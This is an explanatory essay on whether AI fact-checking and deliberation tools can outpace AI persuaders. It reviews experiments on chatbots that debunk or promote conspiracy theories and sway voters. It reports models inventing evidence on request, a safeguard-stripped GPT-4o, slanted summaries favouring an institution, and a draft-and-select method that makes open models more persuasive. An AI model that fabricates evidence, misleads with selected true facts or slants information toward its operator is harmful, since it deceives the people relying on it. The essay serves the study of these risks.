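# Epistemic and deliberation tools built on language models capable of persuasion

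## What are AI epistemic tools, and why might they depend on the ability to persuade?

AI epistemic tools are software that helps people reach more accurate or better-reasoned beliefs. The most capable ones run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Deliberation tools, a related family, help groups exchange views, understand where their members disagree, or settle on a joint position. Both pose a problem because a system that can explain the truth well enough to change someone's mind can probably also persuade people of other conclusions, including false ones.

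A well-known experiment shows how closely the two abilities are related. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarized the theory in a short statement, and each participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. One person doubted that airliners could have brought down the twin towers, because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024), the chatbot answered that the fuel reaches up to 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, hot enough for steel to lose its strength and the structure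 to collapse. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with 1 to 3% among people who chatted with the model about something neutral. The effect had not faded two months later.

People build epistemic tools to do exactly this, and it is persuasion in the ordinary sense. The researchers instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" participants out of their belief, and gave it each person's reasons and starting rating so that it could tailor its arguments.

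In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the study. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that a merging error had put stray rows into the public dataset. The researchers had reported the problems themselves, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, puts 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, but the fall in belief is still about 20%. The effect therefore looks solid, though it is easy to oversell. In the first of the study's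 two experiments, most people who debated the chatbot still believed afterwards, and only 27% ended up below the midpoint of the scale.

Debunking is one job among several. Four kinds of tool come up again and again:

- Fact-checkers compare a claim with the evidence and report whether it holds up.
- Forecasting aids estimate how likely a future event is, or help a person make the estimate.
- Argument mappers lay out the reasons for and against a position and show how they connect.
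- Consensus-finders take in the opinions of a divided group and look for, or write, statements that most members can accept.

In principle, none of these tools has to make arguments. A forecasting aid, for example, can output only a number. But people have little reason to trust a number without an explanation, and once the tool provides one, it is producing text meant to convince them.

### What a language model is, and what further training adds

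A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on writing, often hundreds of billions of words or more according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by such models. They adjust the program's internal numbers until it is good at guessing how a passage continues. The result of this stage is called a base model. It writes by guessing a word or piece of a word, adding it to the passage and guessing again. Much human writing exists to change somebody's mind, so a program that predicts such writing well will have picked up a good deal about how people argue, reassure, flatter and sell, even if its developers did not try to make it persuasive at this stage.

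A base model is trained to continue passages. Post-training is further training that pushes it towards a chosen behaviour, such as answering questions helpfully. In one common method, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Since no company can hire enough people to judge every answer, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each text a score. In the usual version, if one text scores higher than another by a gap *d*, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 50% when the gap is zero and about 73% when it is one. Developers then train the language model to write texts that score well, or have it write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score.

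The same training process produces different systems depending on whether raters are asked "Which answer is more accurate?" or "Which answer changed your mind?" In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that the second question is far cheaper to ask, because anyone can report whether a text persuaded them, while checking that an explanation is correct takes an expert in the subject. She calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending in a report of what the person now thinks. Developers who don't intend to build a persuasive system can still drift towards one by training on customers' ratings, which tend to reward telling people what they want to hear.

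### Persuasion, manipulation and discernment

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is narrower and means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. Both can produce true or false beliefs. For example, a friend who convinces you of a wrong statistic in good faith has persuaded you without manipulating you. If an official invents a frightening story to get people vaccinated, that is manipulation even if the vaccine works.

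By this standard the debunking chatbot did fairly well. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and a professional fact-checker who reviewed 128 of its claims found 127 true and one misleading. The chatbot also praised one participant for "critically examining historical events" before disagreeing with them. It is hard to say whether this was courtesy or a way of lowering the participant's guard, which is part of why researchers find manipulation much harder to measure than persuasion. In Forethought's *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests an approach borrowed from the researcher Tom Davidson, which is to train AI systems to spot arguments that persuade equally well whether their conclusion is true or false. Praise would work for either side, while the burning temperature of jet fuel helps only the side that has the facts, unless the other side invents evidence.

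Persuading people out of a false belief, even honestly, does not show that they have become better at telling true claims from false ones. Discernment measures this ability by how much more people believe true claims than false ones. Suppose readers rate a set of claims from 0 to 100, giving the true ones 70 on average and the false ones 40. Their discernment is 30. Suppose they then use one of three imaginary tools.

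| | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using any tool | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After a tool that lowers every belief by 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| After a tool that lowers only false beliefs | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| After a tool that lowers true beliefs even more | 35 | 20 | 15 |

Each tool cuts belief in false claims by 20 points, so an experiment that measured only those beliefs would rate the tools equally. But a tool that lowers every belief by the same amount only makes its users more doubtful, and the tool in the bottom row leaves its users worse off than before.

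The debunking study offers a check of this kind because some conspiracies really happened. The chatbot could not talk people out of believing in MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments on unwitting subjects, and belief rose in some conversations about true conspiracies. David Rand told the Los Angeles Times that the bot was "essentially following facts". That is reassuring about this chatbot under these instructions, but it does not carry over to the same technology under other instructions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that belief in conspiracy theories rose when language models were told to argue for them.

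### The idea of building the tools first

Kokotajlo (2020) anticipated this in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay labelled as speculation and written the year OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. The full text, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, lists six kinds of persuasion tool: analysers that test and target messages, feeds that select what people see, chatbots, coaches that advise a human persuader, drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs that trick other AI systems into agreeing. The uses it gives for a persuasive chatbot include convincing people that certain conspiracy theories are false and that certain governments are good.

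Kokotajlo thought progress in language modelling would help persuaders in particular. It would make it cheap to hold conversations with users and to measure things like their ideology, which developers could then train systems to shift. He forecast that collective reasoning would worsen gradually rather than collapse suddenly. He thought it possible but not probable that the truth would win out if every side had equally strong tools, though he allowed that people might make this happen in some domains by setting the rules of the debate.

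Barnes considered when AI might become highly persuasive and saw decent reasons for doubt. Humans evolved among other humans who wanted to manipulate them, so easy tricks should be rare, and political canvassing seems to have small effects. But persuasion is currently limited by the supply of personal attention, and AI companions or assistants could supply any amount of it. Barnes set a high bar for "highly competent" persuasion. Someone who knows the AI may be lying, and can talk to it for as long as they like, must have about an even chance of coming away trusting it above other sources. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 30% each for a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant, but called the numbers "very made-up".

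*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that society should build truthful AI systems, adopt them and learn to trust them before AI persuasion gets too strong. Once strong persuaders are widespread, whoever controls them can co-opt any attempt to certify an AI as truthful. Assistants and filters that track the truth can protect people who already rely on them.

This is a case of differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The protection must arrive early enough or improve fast enough to matter, but nobody has to halt the dangerous technology.

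Finnveden has since made the fullest case for advancing the epistemic uses of AI first. Trust takes years to earn, so an institution that people will need later has to start building its track record now. People may also accept a method more readily before they know which side of their controversies it will favour. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden also proposes a target called "asymmetric persuasion", meaning how capable an AI is of persuading people of true things compared with persuading them of anything at all. This is related to discernment, but it is a property of the AI rather than of people. A system without this asymmetry will improve its users' discernment only for as long as its operator wants it to.

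### The dependence argument

All of this supposes that the tools can get ahead of the persuaders. There is a simple argument that they cannot:

1. A good epistemic tool needs general language competence. It has to grasp what a person believes and why, find the evidence that bears on it, and explain that evidence in terms the person can follow.
2. General language competence includes the ability to persuade, towards false claims as well as true ones.
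3. So anyone who can build a good epistemic tool can already build a persuader, and the tools cannot come first.

Costello and colleagues expected the debunking chatbot to succeed because a language model has access to a vast store of information and can tailor its counterarguments to the individual. Both abilities could also help it persuade people of false claims.

Still, each step can be disputed. Some useful tools, such as a program that retrieves existing fact-checks, may not need a model that writes text, so the first premise would not apply to them. The second premise depends heavily on the word "includes". A general model may have a latent ability, but turning it into a finished product may take a lot of extra training. The conclusion is about which system people can build first, whereas Barnes was at least as concerned with which one they come to trust first, and two abilities that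 become available at the same time can spread at very different speeds.

The strength of the argument depends on what epistemic tools share with systems built to persuade. They might share only a base model, as when a fact-checker and a propaganda bot run on the same general system. In that case, general AI progress brings persuasive ability whether or not anyone builds fact-checkers, so a developer's decision to build one has little or no effect on the danger.

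Sharing a trained component, or the objective behind the training, would be more serious, because work on the tool would then also advance the persuader. Consider a reward model that predicts which statements people will endorse. A consensus-finder can use it to choose wording that a divided group will accept, and a political campaign could use it in the same way for a target audience. A reward model that predicts how experts will judge a text's accuracy is much less useful to the campaign.

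Finally, the overlap may lie in what the deployed system does, which operators can change without changing the underlying model. Costello and colleagues found in the 2026 experiments that a plain instruction to give only accurate information made the models far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. The instruction changed how the models used their abilities without removing any. Whoever writes the instructions controls this kind of safeguard, so a propagandist who writes their own can leave it out.

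## How persuasive are language models, and what makes them persuasive?

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, letting some of them talk to a persuader, and then asking everyone again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the average final rating of those who talked to the persuader and that of a control group who didn't.

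Early studies suggested that language models are about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared the two. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But results varied widely between studies, and the evidence is dated, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the models range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the twelve comparisons, people read a single fixed message and could not reply.

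Conversations about elections gave clearer evidence of how persuasive models can be. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, people talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens and told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris model had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. According to Bailey and Torres's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (2025), this was roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. People who already favoured the model's candidate moved less. Similar experiments before the 2025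 elections in Canada and Poland had similar results.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots and campaign adverts in the same experiment, which avoids the risk of comparing results across experiments with different participants. A campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition raised support by about 14 percentage points, and conversations with four chatbots raised it by about 20. However, the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words.

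### Size, personal data, instructions and training

The largest study of what makes a model persuasive is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The study reports 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. The researchers varied the model's size, the information it had about the person, the strategy recommended in its instructions, and how they trained it.

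*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with far more participants and found that conversation was much more persuasive. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved participants by about 3 points more.

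Larger models were more persuasive, but only modestly. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same post-training to a range of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the base model added about 1.8 points. Commercial models, whose developers do their own post-training and keep the details secret, showed no reliable trend. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The difference apparently arose because OpenAI changed the post-training between August 2024 and March 2025.

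Personal data made even less difference. Many people fear that AI will bring "microtargeting", the tailoring of political messages to individuals that made the firm Cambridge Analytica notorious. The researchers gave some models the participant's opening rating and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. The data added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. This shows that giving a model personal data adds little, not that tailoring is useless, since a model without the data can still respond to whatever the person types.

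The model's instructions mattered more. The baseline instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, while seven alternatives included particular strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's own moral values. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the baseline's 8.3. Appeals to moral values did worse than the baseline, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing.

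### Training a model to pick persuasive replies

Post-training specifically for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. The method that worked used a reward model, but one that predicted changes of mind instead of approval. The researchers took 56,283 earlier conversations, along with each participant's ratings before and after, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict how far a conversation would shift someone's opinion. They then used it as follows:

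1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model drafts at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far and scores each draft by how much it expects that reply to change the participant's mind.
4. The participant sees only the draft with the highest score, and the process starts again with their next message.

This method does not change the persuading model itself. All of the gain comes from discarding the weaker drafts, so the method is easy to add to almost any model, including one small enough to run on a laptop. When Hackenburg and colleagues added it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made the Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system.

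Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method, possibly because their drafts are so similar that using the reward model to pick the best one makes little difference. Training open models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

Barnes's 2021 worry looks well founded here. Participants' ratings, which are cheap to collect, were enough to train a working persuasion selector, and the rest came from general-purpose models that other companies had already built. A group without the money to train a leading model could do the same, and using an open model would also let it avoid any restrictions that commercial developers place on theirs.

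### Information density and the cost to accuracy

To find out what the persuasive conversations had in common, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims the models made in each conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Conversations with more claims were more persuasive. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Although the researchers had not set the reward model to select for facts, the replies it picked for the open models contained about one extra claim per conversation.

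A second model, with access to web search, then rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The study counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Among the open models, selecting replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

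The researchers also estimated how persuasive a model could be if someone combined the most effective options. Persuasion rose from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and to 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. Multiplying these averages suggests that a participant would encounter roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

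The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and took part in the study, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that the study does not show false claims to be more persuasive than true ones. Accuracy may fall because a model trying to pack in facts runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material. David Rand, an author of both this study and the *Nature* one, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

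Some of the study's results support this reading. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. I find the failed imitation training more informative, since it made the open models about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged. Models can therefore become more accurate without becoming less persuasive, although the methods that increased persuasion most did reduce accuracy.

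Telling models to stick to facts may not be enough to make them accurate, though. The models in the *Nature* study had that instruction, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

There is also evidence against the claim that facts are what persuade people. Chen and colleagues gave the same fact-heavy instruction to newer models, on two US policy issues, and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 a little, but GPT-5's effect dropped from about 20 percentage points to 11. The researchers also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change. Urging people to act, for example by signing a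 petition, had the strongest association, but a chatbot may only suggest this once somebody has already started to change their mind. The drop for GPT-5 is stronger evidence, because they randomly assigned the instruction each participant's chatbot received. At the least, telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

### Why AI beats expert persuaders

A comparison of AI and human persuaders gives better evidence about the role of information. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. In the first three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues.

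| Human persuaders | Who they were | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
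| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, the debaters made about 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

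The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In the constrained version, the AI waited 92 seconds on average and wrote about 55 words. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day, lowering it after replies had run long. Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points in either direction.

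Constraining the AI is informative because AI may differ from human persuaders in having more knowledge, writing more clearly or staying calmer, and an ordinary comparison cannot show which of these differences matters. The constrained AI had the same knowledge and strategy as the unconstrained one, and its conversations had as many turns. People were randomly assigned to a version. If better knowledge or rhetoric were enough to explain the AI's lead, the constrained AI should have kept some of it. Instead, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters when it had to write at their pace, and its advantage came from being able to say far more in the same conversation.

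This doesn't settle whether facts, rather than just the amount of text, made the AI persuasive. The limits cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered ratings of how well understood they felt by only about 7. Across the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and predicted it better than the number of words did. Something else that comes with long, fast replies could still play a role.

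Language models may be persuasive partly because people resist them less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants talked to a language model after being told that their partner was either an AI or another person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people see an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. In the debating experiments, participants weren't told which partners were AI, but they rated the constrained version as more human-like. They may therefore have argued harder against it, which would explain part of its weaker performance without reference to facts.

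People's beliefs about an AI can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. It was less persuasive to those warned beforehand that its training data favoured the opposing party.

### Donations, and how long the effects last

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the option of donating some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. It raised the average donation by 21p over the control group, about three times the canvassers'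 7p, though each participant had only £1 at stake.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. By contrast, the effect of Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations had not declined after two months. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate, and people outside a paid study may not complete even one.

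### What epistemic tools have in common with persuaders

If information density is the main source of AI's advantage, the dependence argument gets stronger, because a fact-checker or debunking chatbot also needs to find relevant facts within seconds and fit them to what someone has just said. Limits on speed and length removed the AI's lead over the debaters, but participants also said they had learned less. A regulator who imposed such limits on every chatbot would make chatbots worse at tutoring as well as at propaganda.

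What makes a model persuasive only partly overlaps with what makes it a good epistemic tool. A persuader needs facts that favour one side, while a good epistemic tool should also present the facts that favour the other. A reward model trained to predict changes of mind has no obvious use in a tool that only reports whether a claim is true. A persuasive message can also be dense with information and still be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

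Users have difficulty telling these systems apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Developers who tune an epistemic tool on how informative users find it could therefore reward the same dense mixture of true and false claims that the persuaders produced. To avoid this, they would need to check whether the claims are accurate.

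## Do true claims persuade better than false ones when an AI argues for them?

An AI might persuade people more when it argues for a true claim than for a false one, since true claims usually have more evidence behind them. Researchers call this difference the truth advantage. Suppose a chatbot moves listeners 6 points towards a true claim and 4 towards a false one. If it became twice as persuasive, it would move them 12 and 8 points, and the truth advantage would grow from 2 points to 4. More persuasive AI would then help accurate beliefs on balance, even if honest and dishonest people used it equally. But if the chatbot moved people equally far towards true and false claims, doubling its persuasiveness would still give no truth advantage, and AI persuasion would help whoever used it most.

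### The 2024 debunking experiment

Before 2024, many researchers thought that evidence has little effect on people who believe conspiracy theories, because the theories meet deep psychological needs. According to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), David Rand and his colleagues suspected instead that believers had never seen good evidence against their own version of the theory, which a human debunker may not have heard before.

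The debunking chatbot described earlier was their test of this idea, and its effect of about 20% was large by the standards of the field. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who called the theory central to their worldview. Participants also became more willing to unfollow people who spread conspiracy theories online. In February 2026 the study won a prize from the association that publishes *Science*, as Retraction Watch reported. In June the journal issued a warning about the data, but the effect was nearly the same in the corrected archive.

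*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversations on 1,297 people to find out why they worked. The effect persisted through most of the changes and depended mainly on relevant facts and evidence.

This result cannot show that true claims persuade better than false ones, because the chatbot argued against theories that were nearly all false, and no comparable group heard it argue for them.

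### The same chatbot arguing for and against

Costello and colleagues added the missing comparison in the 2026 experiments, which involved 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for something false.

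The table gives the results for every model except GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow its instructions. A model with web access scored the factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

| Model and instructions | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
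| GPT-4o, safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, allowed to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.55 | 10.98 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

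The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained not to refuse requests. Average belief in the theory rose 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell 12.1 points when the AI argued against it, a difference too small to tell the two effects apart. But large changes were more common when the AI argued against the theory: 16% of participants moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. The AI persuaded many people that there might be something in their theory, and a smaller number to more or less abandon it. This is weak evidence that true claims are better at producing large changes of mind.

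Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments higher than the debunking version's, at an average of 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84, and said it gave them more information they hadn't heard before. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more with the misleading version. One reason may be that it argued for something they already half believed.

The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards. The safeguards made almost no difference, and the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant wondered whether the government was using chemtrails, supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose from 49% to 99%.

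The researchers then told participants that the AI might have lied, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had read the whole conversation, rebutted the false claims. The chemtrail believer's confidence dropped to 10%. On average, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, to below its starting level. Later correction can therefore undo the effect, but these conditions were close to ideal, and a propagandist's audience would have none of them. The correction was a compulsory part of the study and came within minutes, from a system that had the exact claims to rebut.

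### The truth instruction

The only change in the third experiment was an instruction telling standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. False claims fell to 5.9% when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 4.0% when it argued against one. Its persuasive effect when promoting conspiracy theories dropped by roughly two-thirds, to 4.55 points, while its effect when debunking them, at 10.98 points, was not clearly different from before.

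In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't really try. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, it did argue for the theory but had only 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides. But judging from their figures, those conversations account for a little under half of the reduction, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

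This result needs some care because the researchers recruited people separately for each experiment. Those who got the truth-constrained model were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second experiment. If the younger group had simply been harder to persuade, the debunking effect should have shrunk too, but it hardly did.

The last experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models with their normal safeguards in place and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all complied most of the time. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. OpenAI's training apparently had an effect similar to the truth instruction, even though the prompt didn't include it.

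On average, then, listeners gave true claims little or no advantage over false ones. The advantage appeared when instructions or training built it into the system, which three of the four developers had not done. Lying more didn't clearly help either. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, with less than half Gemini's share of false claims, though the two models differ in many other ways.

People were more careful about what they would repeat. Before and after the conversation, participants in the last experiment wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much weaker effects. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion willing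 to share a supportive post by about 9 points, and even those increases could have been due to chance. Debunking reduced sharing even among people whose private belief it had not changed, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. The experiment measured only intentions, since nobody published their posts. If people act on those intentions, false beliefs planted by an AI would spread less easily than corrections.

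### Misleading people with true facts

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.55 points even when instructed to be truthful. The earlier effects were not mainly due to lies either. Even when GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, most of what it said for the theories was accurate, and the most accurate quarter of those conversations still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

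Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. A persuader could argue for chemtrails this way. Governments do pay for cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles to make it rain, and in the 1950s the US Army did spray a chemical powder over American cities to see how it would spread. Someone who hears these two facts together may start to wonder about the white lines in the sky, though neither is evidence that airliners are spraying anything. The persuader has no reason to add that the lines are mostly ice, formed from water vapour in the exhaust.

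A persuader can mislead people with only true claims by choosing which facts to present, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find nothing wrong. Suppose ten independent facts bear on a theory, four for it and six against. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that the theory is true, and each fact against halves them. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten should end at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. Someone who hears only the four in favour, and takes them to be a fair sample, will end at 16 to 1, or about 94%.

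To see what is wrong with the second account, a checker needs to know about the six missing facts. That requires forming some view of the evidence as a whole, which is much harder than looking up a claim. The checker also has to judge how much each fact should count, and people who disagree about the conclusion will often disagree about that too.

Even a list of missing facts wouldn't be enough. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested whether language models slant a fixed set of facts when working for someone with a stake in the outcome. They wrote 160 scenarios in which a person faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gave the model six facts to summarize, three that favoured the institution's goal and three that counted against it. In one version, they asked the model to help the person decide. In the other, they told it that it worked for the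 institution and what the institution wanted, such as more customers, but didn't tell it to mislead.

The twelve tested model set-ups rarely left facts out. On a scale where dropping one unfavourable fact would count as 0.33, the average change was never more than about 0.03. But in all twelve, favourable facts tended to move nearer the front, and the wording shifted in the institution's favour. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900". The shift in wording was equivalent to changing between 15 and 30 of every 100 facts from neutral to favourable language.

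These scores describe the summaries and don't measure how many readers would decide differently. But they show that a tool can state true facts, leave almost none out, and still be biased towards its operator. Giannouris and colleagues could measure the bias because they had written all the facts themselves and had a neutral summary by the same model for comparison, but someone checking a conversation about the 9/11 attacks has neither.

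GPT-5.2 avoided the problem of selective facts differently, by mostly declining to argue for the conclusion. This works for well-known conspiracy theories because the model has already learned that they are false, but it is less useful when the answer isn't settled.

### Conspiracy theories about unfolding events

Conspiracy theories often start in the days after a shocking event, when there is little evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report experiments run about a week after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed responses from 472 people with conspiratorial views of the Trump shooting and 1,042 with conspiratorial views of the Kirk shooting. Some talked to a version of Google's Gemini that tried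 to change their minds, some read a sheet of 15 checked facts, and the rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

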